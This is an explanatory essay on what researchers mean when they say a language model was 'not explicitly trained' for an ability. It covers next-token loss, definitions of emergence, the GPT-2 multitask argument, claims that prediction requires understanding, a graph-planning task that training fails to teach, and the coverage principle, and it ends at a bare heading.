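# What "not explicitly trained" means for models trained to predict text

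## Next-token prediction and the phrase "not explicitly trained"

A large language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each small piece of text that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers run the model over a very large body of text from websites, books and forums, and adjust it so that its predictions improve. The resulting models can also translate, add numbers, write code and answer questions, and researchers often say that a model was "not explicitly trained" to do such things. The phrase is hard to pin down because a model that can add will predict a page of worked sums better than one that cannot, and pretraining adjusts the model to predict better.

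### One sentence, token by token

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, introduces the subject with the line "Mary had a little lamb". If each word is one token, the line has five tokens and yields four predictions. In each, the model uses the context (the tokens so far) to predict the next token in the line. The probabilities in the table are invented. "Before" is a model partway through pretraining, and "after" is the same model some updates later.

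| Context | Actual next token | Probability before | −ln(probability) before | Probability after | −ln(probability) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | had | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.06 | 2.81 |
| Mary had | a | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.32 | 1.14 |
| Mary had a | little | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| Mary had a little | lamb | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Average (the loss) | | | 1.68 | | 1.50 |

The figure in the bottom row is the loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the actual next token:

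$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

θ stands for the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), x_t for the token to predict, x_{<t} for its context and T for the number of predictions. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the formula as a sum, without dividing by T; for a fixed body of text, the same parameters minimise both versions. The loss is measured in nats when the formula uses natural logarithms, and a lower loss is better. A model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. A model that gave each of the four tokens a probability of about 0.19 would have a loss of 1.68 nats.

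Lowering the loss requires knowing which way to move each parameter. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The slope of the loss at one position with respect to a token's score is the token's probability, minus one if that token came next. In the last row of the table, before the updates, the slope for "lamb" is 0.80 − 1 = −0.20, so raising its score lowers the loss. If "sheep" had a probability of 0.02, its slope would be +0.02, so lowering its score would lower the loss. An absurd continuation with the same probability would have the same slope, because the slope doesn't depend on how close a token's meaning is to that of the token that came next.

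An algorithm called backpropagation traces these slopes back through the model to the parameters, of which GPT-3, a model that OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion. The result is the gradient, a list of how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. Each update takes a small step against it:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

where η sets the size of the step. CSET describes the whole cycle as guessing, checking and updating. Pretraining repeats it over an enormous quantity of text.

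Most contexts have more than one possible continuation. Suppose that ten texts in the training distribution (the mix of texts, with their frequencies, from which developers draw examples) contain the words "Mary had a little", and that eight continue with "lamb", one with "money" and one with "trouble". A model that sees only those four words does best on average by giving the three continuations probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Its average loss is then 0.64 nats, and further training can't lower it unless the model also sees earlier text. If the passage has been about debts, "money" becomes more likely, and a model that can use this information gets a lower loss. The loss formula has no term for debts or nursery rhymes, but the updates still favour parameters that detect them.

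Pretraining alone produces a base model. Given the opening "Now I will write a Python function to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit", a base model may well continue with working code, because code is a likely continuation. CSET warns that the same model would probably not give a useful answer to the polite request "Please write a Python function to convert from Celsius to Fahrenheit". In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples or rewards, which turns it into a product that follows instructions. An ability of the finished product may come partly from either stage, so any statement about what a model was trained to do should take both into account.

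### Text supplies its own labels

For many years machine learning mostly meant building a model for one task from data made for that task. In supervised learning, each training example has an input and a label. The input might be an X-ray image and the label a doctor's note saying whether it shows a tumour. The model produces an answer for the input, and the training program compares the answer with the label and updates the model. People have to write the labels, which is slow and costly. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Stanford, points out that this cost puts a practical limit on how much labelled data anyone can collect.

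Raw text avoids the problem because it already contains the labels. For the input "Mary had a little", the label is the next word, "lamb", so nobody has to annotate anything. A text of a thousand tokens contains 999 such pairs of input and label. This is usually called self-supervised learning. It also includes filling in words missing from the middle of a sentence, as BERT, a Google model from 2018, learned to do.

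In the X-ray example, the labels record tumours, so the model is explicitly trained to detect tumours. If it also learned to recognise the make of the X-ray machine, it would have learned something outside that task. A text model is also trained on one task, predicting the next token, but that task includes many others because what a prediction requires varies from line to line. After "The actress that played Rose in the 1997 film Titanic is named", the next token is the beginning of Kate Winslet's name, and predicting it requires a fact about cinema. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) uses the opening "The Earth revolves around the ...", where a good prediction draws on grammar, word meaning and astronomy together.

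### How researchers use the phrase

The best-known use of the phrase concerns GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters as its predecessor, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. Bommasani and colleagues report that GPT-3 could take on a new task from a description in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. They call this ability, known as in-context learning, "an emergent property that was neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". The sentence claims both that the training did not specifically target the ability and that the people who ran the training did not expect it, and either claim could be true without the other.

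Their general definition of emergence is even looser. They call a system's behaviour emergent when it is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed", which contrasts it with behaviour programmed by hand. In their history of the field, even the machine learning of the 1990s involved emergence, because an algorithm inferred from examples how to do a task that engineers would earlier have spelled out in rules. The tumour detector's behaviour therefore counts as emergent, even though the detector was explicitly trained for its task.

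Developers still write this way. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. In the company's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute these to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Read plainly, this means that the company aimed to improve programming, and skill at breaking programs came with it. They also argue that the model cannot have remembered certain flaws from its training text, because nobody had known of them. That is convincing for the individual flaws, but it does not show how much the training text contained about flaws of the same type, or about how people find and exploit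 them.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news item from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Anthropic "didn't train Claude Mythos Preview on security-related tasks". This is a stronger claim than Anthropic's own. If Anthropic trained the model on a broad mix of programming tasks, some of which involved security, without setting out to produce a security expert, its statement would still be true but the news item's would be false.

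*Me, Myself, and π* (2026), a study of whether language models can report on their own behaviour, uses the phrase more narrowly. The researchers further trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer 500 questions with randomly assigned words. The model learned to name those words when asked questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", which had not appeared in that training. The paper's heading for this result is "Introspection is Inferred Without Explicit Training". The training lacked questions in this format, but its examples contained the information needed to answer them. Because the researchers had chosen all 500 questions, they could check the claim for this last round of training, which outsiders can seldom do for a commercial model.

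### Why the phrase is puzzling

Suppose an ability improves the prediction of web text. Then every update that strengthened the ability, other things being equal, lowered the loss, and training did reward it. On this view "not explicitly trained" can mean no more than that nobody wrote the ability's name in the training code, which is true of nearly everything a language model does. (When OpenAI presented GPT-2 in 2019, its researchers had already argued that text contains demonstrations of many tasks and so supervises them.)

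Both descriptions fit a model that OpenAI trained in 2017 to predict product reviews one character at a time. Part of the model became very good at distinguishing favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, "despite never being trained specifically for that", according to a CSET explainer. The explainer infers that information about whether a review was favourable must have helped the model predict how the review would continue. Both statements are reasonable, because no label marked any review as positive or negative, but angry and delighted reviews continue differently, so a model that distinguished between them would have a lower loss.

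There is a mathematical reason to think that next-token prediction can reward more than shallow skills, such as knowing which word tends to follow which. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) proved that optimising next-token prediction in a recurrent neural network, an older design that processes text in sequence, yields a model whose output is very hard to tell from the training text. When the model continues an unseen document that has been cut off at some point, no test of limited complexity that looks at the next k tokens can distinguish its continuation from the real one. This holds for any k if the network is large enough, and the size it needs grows only polynomially with k. The theorem concerns successful optimisation, so it does not establish that any commercial model has got that far, but it does establish what the training aims at.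 If the training text contains correct proofs or well-played chess games, a model that could not produce passable ones would fail the test, so training favours learning to produce them.

It is not obvious that every ability of a language model lowers its loss. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) starts from the observation that training gives a model an incentive to compute whatever helps predict the immediate next token, and asks why models also learn to compute things that don't help with this. So the fact that a model was trained to predict text does not by itself establish that training rewarded a given ability.

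### Six definitions of "emergent property"

Anna Rogers and Alexandra Sasha Luccioni tried to sort out the vocabulary in a paper for ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, found at least four ways in which researchers used "emergent property" of language models, and split the first of them in two. They number the results 3.1 to 3.6:

- **3.1:** a property that a model shows although nobody explicitly trained it for that property. Their example is the remark by Bommasani and colleagues about GPT-3.
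- **3.2:** a property that the model learned from its pretraining data. They describe this as the opposite of 3.1.
- **3.3:** a property that smaller models lack and larger models have.
- **3.4:** a version of 3.3 in which the property also appears sharply, and at a model size that nobody could have foreseen.
- **3.5:** a reading of 3.1, on which a property is emergent if the model was not exposed to training data for it.
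- **3.6:** another reading of 3.1, which turns on what the developers knew. A property they had not noticed counts as emergent, even where the training covered it explicitly.

Remarkably, the same literature uses one word for both 3.1 and 3.2. Rogers and Luccioni suggest that properties of the second sort could be called "learned properties", since models are supposed to learn from data during training.

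Definitions 3.3 and 3.4 concern a different subject, growth with scale. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give the standard illustration, which is three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Researchers dispute how sharp such jumps are, because some abilities improve smoothly with scale when success is measured in finer grades. In related work, researchers study when an ability appears during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines Pythia, an existing family of small language models with ten training runs at each size, each from a different random starting point. The researchers tested copies saved at successive points in each run to see whether the model could continue a repeated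 sequence of digits. The ability appeared at different times in different runs, and it never appeared in some runs of the smallest models.

How suddenly an ability appears doesn't show whether anyone trained for it. Scores on addition could jump from 8% to 80% in models whose training text was full of sums, and an ability absent from the text could in principle improve smoothly. *Computer Audition* (2024), a survey of machine listening, combines the two ideas by defining emergence as the "sudden" appearance of capabilities for which the model was not explicitly trained. Krakauer and colleagues separate them, and list numerical understanding, analogical reasoning and legal reasoning among the abilities that other authors have called emergent only because nobody explicitly trained for them. They would reserve the word for cases in which a network forms new, simplified internal representations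 that support its performance, a usage from the science of complex systems.

That leaves 3.1, which can be read as 3.5 or 3.6. Under 3.5, calling an ability emergent is a claim about the training text, and someone with access to that text could in principle refute it by finding the relevant passages. Rogers and Luccioni know of no evidence that any property is emergent in this sense. Under 3.6, it is a claim about what the developers knew. Rogers and Luccioni give the example of ChatGPT producing plausible-looking chess moves, many of them illegal. This was to be expected given how many chess games are on the Web, whether or not anyone at OpenAI had thought about chess. If such cases count as emergent, they write, then training a language model is "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web".

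### Three senses of "trained for"

The split between 3.5 and 3.6 is a real advance on the bare phrase, but it leaves out the loss. Neither reading asks whether having the ability made the model's predictions better, which was the source of the puzzle in the first place. Adding that question gives three senses in which a behaviour can be trained for:

- **The objective sense:** a behaviour is trained for if having it lowers the loss on the training distribution.
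- **The data sense:** a behaviour is trained for if the training text contains examples of it, or material from which a model can learn it.
- **The designer sense:** a behaviour is trained for if the developers aimed at it when they chose the data, the objective or the model.

The designer sense is close to Rogers and Luccioni's Definition 3.6, but it depends on what the developers were trying to achieve rather than on what they were aware of. These can differ because a developer can foresee an ability without wanting it.

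Completing "Mary had a little" is a simple example of a behaviour that is trained for in two of the three senses but probably not the third. The rhyme is all over the Web, so the behaviour is trained for in the data sense. Getting it right lowers the loss, so it is also trained for in the objective sense. The third sense probably doesn't apply, because it would require a laboratory to have aimed at this behaviour.

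Less trivial abilities raise the same difficulty. *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, a November 2026 article in the Hindustan Times, described a claim by Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his collaborators that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could work out what a much smaller model had been trained to do by inspecting its parameters. They also claimed that Astra could repair a known fault in another model by changing that model's parameters. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who took no part in the work, thought it likely that these abilities emerged only because Astra had been trained on earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. If he is right, the abilities were trained for in the data sense, and calling them emergent can only be a claim about what OpenAI intended or about the loss. Anthropic's sentence about Mythos Preview is a claim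 in the designer sense. By itself, it is compatible with training text that included a lot of security research, and with a loss that fell each time the model got better at predicting that text.

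## The argument that predicting text supervises every task in it

If an ability helps to predict a text, then a model with the lowest possible loss on that text ought to have it. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper on GPT-2 by Radford, Wu and colleagues, uses this argument to explain how a model could answer questions or translate without being given a dataset for either task. The argument holds only under conditions that no actual model fully meets. If it held without conditions, every task in the training text would be trained for in the objective sense, and calling a language model "not explicitly trained" for one of them would mean very little.

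### The argument in the GPT-2 paper

Radford and colleagues treat a task as a conditional probability distribution. Learning to translate means estimating p(output | input), the probability of each French sentence given an English one. The same English sentence might need to be translated or summarized, so a system that performs several tasks has to model p(output | input, task).

Engineers had often supplied the task by building separate parts of a network for separate jobs. Radford and colleagues took from earlier work by McCann and others the observation that language can state the task, the input and the output in one sequence. A translation example becomes the instruction "translate to french", then the English text, then the French text. A reading exercise becomes the instruction "answer the question", followed by a document, a question and an answer. Written like this, the task is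 simply more context, and p(output | input, task) is among the probabilities that a language model estimates anyway, since it builds the probability of a whole sequence from next-token predictions:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Supervised training on the translation example would count the loss only on the French tokens, while language-model training counts it on every token, including the instruction and the English. The supervised loss is therefore the text loss evaluated on part of the sequence. Radford and colleagues conclude that the global minimum of the text loss, where no change to the model could lower it, is also a global minimum of the supervised loss.

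### Why minimising the whole minimises each part

The paper states the conclusion in a sentence, but the proof is short. Group all the predictions in a corpus by their context c. Let w(c) be the share of predictions that have this context, q(x | c) the frequency with which token x actually follows it, and p(x | c) the model's probability. Then

$$L(p) = \sum_c w(c)\,\ell_c(p), \qquad \ell_c(p) = -\sum_x q(x \mid c)\ln p(x \mid c)$$

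Each term ℓ_c is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the actual frequencies, as they did for "lamb", "money" and "trouble". Suppose the model can set its prediction for each context without affecting the others. If some term with a positive weight were above its minimum, lowering that term alone would reduce the total. So when the total is at its minimum, every term with a positive weight is too. The supervised loss is a positively weighted sum of the terms where the next token belongs to an answer, so it must also be at its minimum. The converse is false, because a model could translate perfectly and still predict nonsense for the English half of the sequence.

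The size of the weights makes no difference to this result. Suppose 99% of the predictions in a corpus are of prose and 1% are of answers to sums such as "3 + 8 =". Each sum adds two digits from 0 to 9, all 100 pairs are equally common, and each answer is a single token. A model that predicts answers only from how often each one occurs has a loss of 2.79 nats on them, while a model that adds correctly has a loss of zero. Prose always has several possible continuations, so suppose that the lowest possible loss on it is 2.50 nats.

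| Model | Loss on prose | Loss on answers | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker prose, no addition | 2.60 | 2.79 | 2.602 |
| Weaker prose, addition | 2.60 | 0 | 2.574 |
| Best prose, no addition | 2.50 | 2.79 | 2.503 |
| Best prose, addition | 2.50 | 0 | 2.475 |

Only the model that does both reaches the minimum. That would still be so if the sums made up one prediction in a billion.

The predictor with the lowest loss matches the text, however, even where the text is wrong. If a tenth of the sums in the corpus had wrong answers, the best predictor would give wrong answers a tenth of the probability. Nearly everyone who writes out "5 + 4 =" follows it with "9", but people who write about alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, put down whatever they believe, and a perfect predictor would reproduce their guesses in the same proportions. Beren (2025), in *The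 Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience*, recalls a more ambitious version of the argument, in which people reasoned from the sum that prediction alone would teach mathematics, and then supposed that a model could complete "The solution to alignment is:" with a good solution.

### Where the conclusion fails

Suppose a model has the capacity to learn either addition or the finer points of prose, but not both. Its overall loss is 2.503 nats if it learns the finer points of prose and 2.574 if it learns addition instead, so training on this corpus favours the model that can't add. Supervised training on the sums alone would favour the one that can. Training on the whole corpus favours learning addition only if doing so raises the loss on prose by less than about 0.028 nats. GPT-2 was also far from the minimum loss. Radford and colleagues report that all four sizes of the model still underfit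 WebText, the 40 gigabytes of web pages on which they trained it.

Large models also don't meet the proof's conditions, because they compute all their predictions with the same parameters and can't adjust each one separately. In an extreme case, a model cannot distinguish two contexts. A certain token follows the first context, which accounts for 99% of the cases, with a probability of 0.1, and always follows the second. The best single probability for the token is the weighted average, 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.109, which gives a loss of 2.22 nats in the rarer context. A model that could tell the contexts apart would have a loss of zero there.

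Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, identified a related limit in the last step of most language models. The model condenses the context into d numbers and uses them to compute scores for all V tokens in its vocabulary. In the largest GPT-2, d is 1,600 and V is 50,257. When d is smaller than V, reaching the minimum loss guarantees only that the model's probabilities agree with the true ones in d weighted sums. The probabilities of individual tokens may still be wrong.

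Shared parameters prevent a model from setting each prediction independently, as the proof assumes it can, but they also let it carry a skill from one context to another. A model that could set each prediction independently would be a lookup table, and learning "3 + 8 =" would not improve its prediction after "3 + 9 =". Most long contexts occur only once, so such a model would be useless on almost any new text.

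Developers also stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. In the toy corpus, the gradient of the overall loss is 0.99 times the gradient of the prose loss plus 0.01 times the gradient of the answer loss. At a given step size, a parameter that affects only the sums therefore moves a hundredth as far in each update as it would in training on sums alone. Radford and colleagues describe their setup as a "slightly toy setting" and write that the problem becomes whether developers can optimise the text loss to convergence in practice. In their preliminary experiments, sufficiently large models learned several tasks this way, but learning was "much slower" than under explicit supervision.

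Finally, a prompt may have a form that never occurs in the training text, so its weight is zero. Saunshi and colleagues state that the minimum fixes the model's prediction for every context with positive probability in the corpus. If the toy corpus writes all its sums in digits, its loss doesn't depend on what the model predicts after "Three plus eight makes". A model at the global minimum could continue with "giraffe". Whether it continues with "eleven" depends on how it generalises, which the proof doesn't cover.

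Radford and colleagues faced this problem because ordinary web pages seldom label their tasks. They speculated that a sufficiently large model would begin to infer and perform the tasks that people demonstrate in natural text, such as a stray translation in an English article, because this helps to predict the text. To test this, they gave GPT-2 tasks without further training. On CoQA, a set of conversations about documents, it scored 55 on F1, a measure of overlap with the reference answers. It matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using the more than 127,000 training examples available for the task.

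Another of their tests shows what goes wrong when the prompt doesn't convey the task. In LAMBADA, a model must predict the last word of sentences that people need at least 50 tokens of context to complete. GPT-2 got 52.66% right, against 19% for an earlier system. Most of its errors were valid continuations of the sentence but could not have ended it. When the researchers filtered out stop words (very common words such as "the"), accuracy rose to 63.24%. In the argument's terms, GPT-2 was estimating p(output | input) when the test required p(output | input, task).

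### Wei's table of tasks

Despite these exceptions, many researchers accept the general picture. Wei, in *Some intuitions about large language models*, describes next-word prediction on large datasets as "massively multi-task learning". He was then a researcher at OpenAI, and his examples pair a context with a likely and an unlikely continuation:

| Task | Context | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
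| Grammar | In my free time, I like to | run | banana |
| Word meaning | I went to the zoo to see giraffes, lions, and | zebras | spoon |
| World knowledge | The capital of Denmark is | Copenhagen | London |
| Sentiment | I was laughing the entire time, the movie was | good | bad |
| Translation | The word for "pretty" in Spanish is | bonita | hola |
| Arithmetic | First grade arithmetic exam: 3 + 8 + 4 = | 15 | 11 |

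Wei concedes that these examples are idealised. He goes word by word through a sentence about the transformer, the design behind most language models, and finds that one prediction calls for a date, another for a comma, and a third for a verb so hard to foresee that he labels it "impossible task?". Readers supply the list of tasks themselves. They could equally classify the sentence about the zoo as an exercise in grammar or in general knowledge, and the loss contains no such categories.

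Wei then writes the overall loss as a weighted average of the losses on an enormous number of tasks, each with a tiny weight. This is the sum from the proof, with contexts grouped into tasks. When the loss falls from 4 to 3, he does not expect every task to improve equally. The model's grammar may already have been perfect, while its mathematics improves a lot. He says that prediction "forces" a model to learn these tasks, which is too strong, because a model whose loss is far above its minimum can still do badly on a task with a tiny weight.

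Later in the same post, Wei writes that the trainer of a language model doesn't explicitly specify its emergent abilities. This and the earlier claim about what prediction forces a model to learn can both be true, because the earlier claim uses "trained for" in the objective sense and this one uses it in the designer sense.

### Does good prediction require understanding?

A stronger claim, the necessity claim, is that a model cannot predict text well enough without the abilities that people used to write it, such as reasoning about causes or keeping track of what other people know. The best-known account of this claim is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay Gwern wrote in response to GPT-3.

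Gwern follows a model through training and measures its errors in bits per character (a bit is about 0.69 nats). A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits. Learning how often letters and spaces occur lowers this to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to between 3 and 4. Learning associations between words, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington", brings it below 3, and at about 2 the model's sentences begin to make sense. People reach about 0.7. Gwern argues that the remaining gap consists of everything the model still gets wrong, such as predicting that ice cream will melt in a freezer. Each such mistake adds very little to the loss, but eliminating all of them would take reasoning and common sense. He concludes that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction."

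Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the same claim to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023. He said that a model which is good at guessing the next token must understand "the underlying reality" that produced it.

The toy corpus contains only 100 different sums, so a model could reach a loss of zero by memorising 100 answers, but few people would say that it could add. Pairs of three-digit numbers give 810,000 sums, and storing a table of them takes much more space than storing a procedure. Gwern himself thinks that a network could probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition takes up, but not all the arithmetic on the Internet, so with enough data it would eventually learn the general method. The necessity claim is therefore most plausible for skills that people exercise on a great many different problems, since a model can memorise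 the answers when the text shows a skill in only a handful of forms.

Gwern called the thesis "logically impeccable" but said that it had never convinced him, because many methods solve every problem in theory while needing impossibly large computers. Learning to reason from text might have required more text than exists, or the models might have spent all their capacity on surface facts. GPT-3's performance changed his mind. It was evidence of how far training had got, which the argument about ideal prediction could not provide. The LessWrong post *larger language models may disappoint you*, whose author is less hopeful about further scaling, describes the enthusiasts' reasoning in the same way. They know that a guarantee in the limit is not enough without some idea of when models will come close to it, and their argument usually rests on GPT-3 being meaningfully smarter than GPT-2. The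 philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) object instead, in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, that the claim that new abilities appear as the error falls can't be falsified, since it doesn't predict which abilities will appear or when.

Sutskever tried to give the argument a firmer theoretical basis in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*. In supervised learning, a model is guaranteed to make few errors on the test if it makes few errors in training, has fewer adjustable parameters than training examples, and faces test cases from the same distribution as the training data. Training on raw text has no such guarantee, he said, because "you optimize one objective but you care about another objective".

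His answer relies on the equivalence of prediction and compression. A good predictor can shrink a file by giving short codes to likely continuations, and any compressor can be turned into a predictor. Let X be a large body of raw text, Y the data for some task, and C the size of a compressed file. A good compressor that receives both files joined together should need no more space than for the two separately:

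$$C(XY) \le C(X) + C(Y)$$

Any saving comes from structure that the text and the task share. Sutskever proposed judging a learning method by its regret, which is how much more help with Y a better method could have got from X. The ideal compressor finds the shortest program that outputs the data. No algorithm can do this in general, but he suggested that training larger and larger networks approximates it. He also granted that X might not help, for instance if it were random noise. A method can therefore have low regret even on a task that the text doesn't help with.

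In the interview, Sutskever had gone further and argued that prediction could take models beyond human performance. One could ask a model what a person with far greater insight than anyone alive would do, and it could extrapolate from ordinary people. But no such person has written any of the training text, so this context has a weight of zero, like the sum written in words. The model's answer then depends entirely on generalisation, and Sutskever has since become more pessimistic about that. Patel (2025), in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, quotes him as saying, "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." Gwern seems to have moved in the same direction. According to Sean Goedecke's summary, Gwern's later view is that models generalise worse than people because they have not "grokked" their main subjects. A network groks when it has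 already memorised its examples and then, after much further training, discovers the underlying rule.

Beren (2026) argues in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* that next-token prediction amounts to matching the distribution of the data, and that a model cannot cheat at this objective. But the model can still use memorised passages and surface correlations to match that distribution, Beren adds.

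### Tasks whose answers affect the next word

Saunshi and colleagues asked which tasks a good but imperfect predictor should help with. They considered only classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. One could compare the model's probabilities for ":)" and ":(" immediately after the review, but both will usually be tiny, since most reviews continue with a word like "The". Adding "This movie is" to the end of the review makes words such as "good" and "boring" likely, and their probabilities indicate whether the review is positive or negative.

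The general method gives each word in the vocabulary a weight, positive for "good" and negative for "boring", and adds up the weighted probabilities. Saunshi and colleagues call a task natural if this method solves it with a small error when it uses the true next-word probabilities and weights of limited size. They prove that a model whose loss is within ε of the minimum can solve natural tasks with an error of order √ε, so halving the bound on the error requires cutting ε to a quarter.

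This is more useful than the global-minimum argument because it applies before training is complete. It also identifies the class of tasks it covers. Whether a review contains an even number of letters is a classification task too, but hardly any next word depends on it, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a language model to be good at it. The authors leave out how networks learn and generalise, which they judged too hard to treat precisely.

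### A task that training on correct answers fails to teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built a task on which the global-minimum argument is correct but training still fails. They begin with a familiar debate, in which defenders of next-token prediction point out that it can represent any distribution over sequences, by the product formula above, and critics reply that errors accumulate. With a 1% chance of error at each token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 0.87. Neither side addresses whether training produces good next-token predictions.

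In their task, several arms run outward from a central node, and each arm is a chain of numbered nodes. The prompt lists all the connections in random order and names the central node and a goal at the end of one arm. The answer is the path from the centre to the goal. An easy way to find it is to start at the goal, trace the connections back to the centre and reverse the result.

During training, a language model predicts each token of an answer from the correct tokens before it, a procedure known as teacher forcing. Once the model has the first node on the correct arm, it can therefore find each later node by looking up what is connected to the node before it, without considering the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its trainer. The shortcut doesn't work for the first node, because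 the centre is connected to every arm. But after the model has learned the shortcut, the first node is the only token left from which it could learn to trace the path backwards. If any step of the tracing is wrong, the predicted node is usually wrong too, so training doesn't reward a partly correct method, and the number of methods to search through grows exponentially with the length of the arm.

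The researchers trained small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, which has a different design, on up to 200,000 graphs, until the models got every training example right. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path about as often as they would by choosing an arm at random, or one time in five when there were five arms. To check the explanation, the researchers supplied a random first node. Except on graphs with many arms, the models nearly always followed that node's arm to its end.

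Two changes to the training support the diagnosis. When the researchers had the models write the path backwards from the goal, even models trained from scratch learned the task. When they hid the correct earlier tokens during training, which removed the shortcut, the models usually failed to fit even the training examples, but on some of the easier graphs they learned to solve new examples. The networks could therefore represent a solution, and gradient updates could find one when the training was changed.

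On a new graph with five arms, a model that guesses evenly among the five possible first nodes has a loss of ln 5, or 1.61 nats, on that token, while a model that plans has a loss of zero. Planning lowers the loss, so it counts as trained for in the objective sense, even though training did not produce it. Comparing the losses of a model with a behaviour and a model without it does not show whether any sequence of updates leads from one to the other. Cao and Vempala's theorem assumes that optimisation succeeds, so it does not rule out such failures.

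The effect of this failure on models trained on the Web is less clear. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a similar failure affects story-writing, where an author may have to decide on a backstory before writing the conflict that precedes it on the page. They also note that tasks with many steps become easier to learn when the training text includes the steps before the answer. In their task, the text does not include those steps before the first node. The follow-up *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) examined whether models trained with teacher forcing can learn the task, which was an open question because earlier work had shown only that they can represent it.

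### The coverage principle

If a lower loss doesn't guarantee a given ability, something else must explain why pretraining prepares models so well for later training. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose that next-token prediction keeps good answers from becoming too improbable. They study Best-of-N, in which a model produces N responses to a prompt and a scoring rule picks the best. This works if the model produces a good response at least occasionally. A model's Best-of-N performance also strongly indicates how well it will do after reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that uses rewards.

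The authors measure this with the coverage profile. Write π_D for the distribution of the training data and π̂ for the trained model. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr\left[\frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

where x is a prompt and y a response drawn from the data. The quantity is the share of responses that the model makes at least N times less probable than the data do, so lower is better. If a response has a probability of 0.5 in the data and 0.01 in the model, the ratio is 50. The response counts as missed for N = 20 but not for N = 100, and 100 attempts would produce it at least once about 63% of the time.

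The ordinary loss can be a poor guide to how well a model covers the possible responses. Suppose one response in a thousand is of a rare kind, and a small training sample contains none. A model that matches the sample exactly gives the rare kind a probability of zero, so its expected loss on new data is infinite, even though it misses only one response in a thousand. The total loss over a response can also grow with its length, even when the model covers most responses well.

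Chen and colleagues prove that a model with the lowest loss on n training examples has, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\hat\pi) \lesssim \frac{1}{\ln N}\,\inf_{\varepsilon>0}\left\{\frac{\ln \mathcal{N}(\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\right\} + \frac{\ln \mathcal{N}(c \ln N) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

for any N of 8 or more. Here 𝒩(α) is the number of representative models needed to approximate every model in the class to within α in log-probability, and c is a constant. The share of missed responses falls as the number of examples grows, and it falls further for larger N. The length of the responses doesn't appear explicitly, though it can enter through 𝒩. The reason lies in the logarithm. Whenever a model makes an actual training response N times too improbable, its loss on that response is higher by ln N, so a model that did this often could not have the lowest loss.

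The theorem assumes that some model in the class matches the data distribution exactly and that training finds the lowest loss on the sample. The paper also analyses ordinary gradient updates for a simplified class of models. These updates improve coverage, but long responses can slow the improvement considerably. Rescaling the gradients removes this slowdown. In an experiment on a graph-reasoning task, the model's distance from the data distribution shrank steadily throughout training, while its coverage sometimes got worse.

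The most important assumption is that the data distribution itself contains good responses to the task with reasonable probability. Otherwise, Chen and colleagues see little hope that pretraining will cover the task. If a tenth of the responses in the data are correct, a model that covers the data well can produce a correct one in a moderate number of attempts, and post-training can make such responses more common. If the data contain no correct responses, the theorem gives no reason to expect one from the model.

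## Trained for in the objective's sense: behaviours that lower the loss

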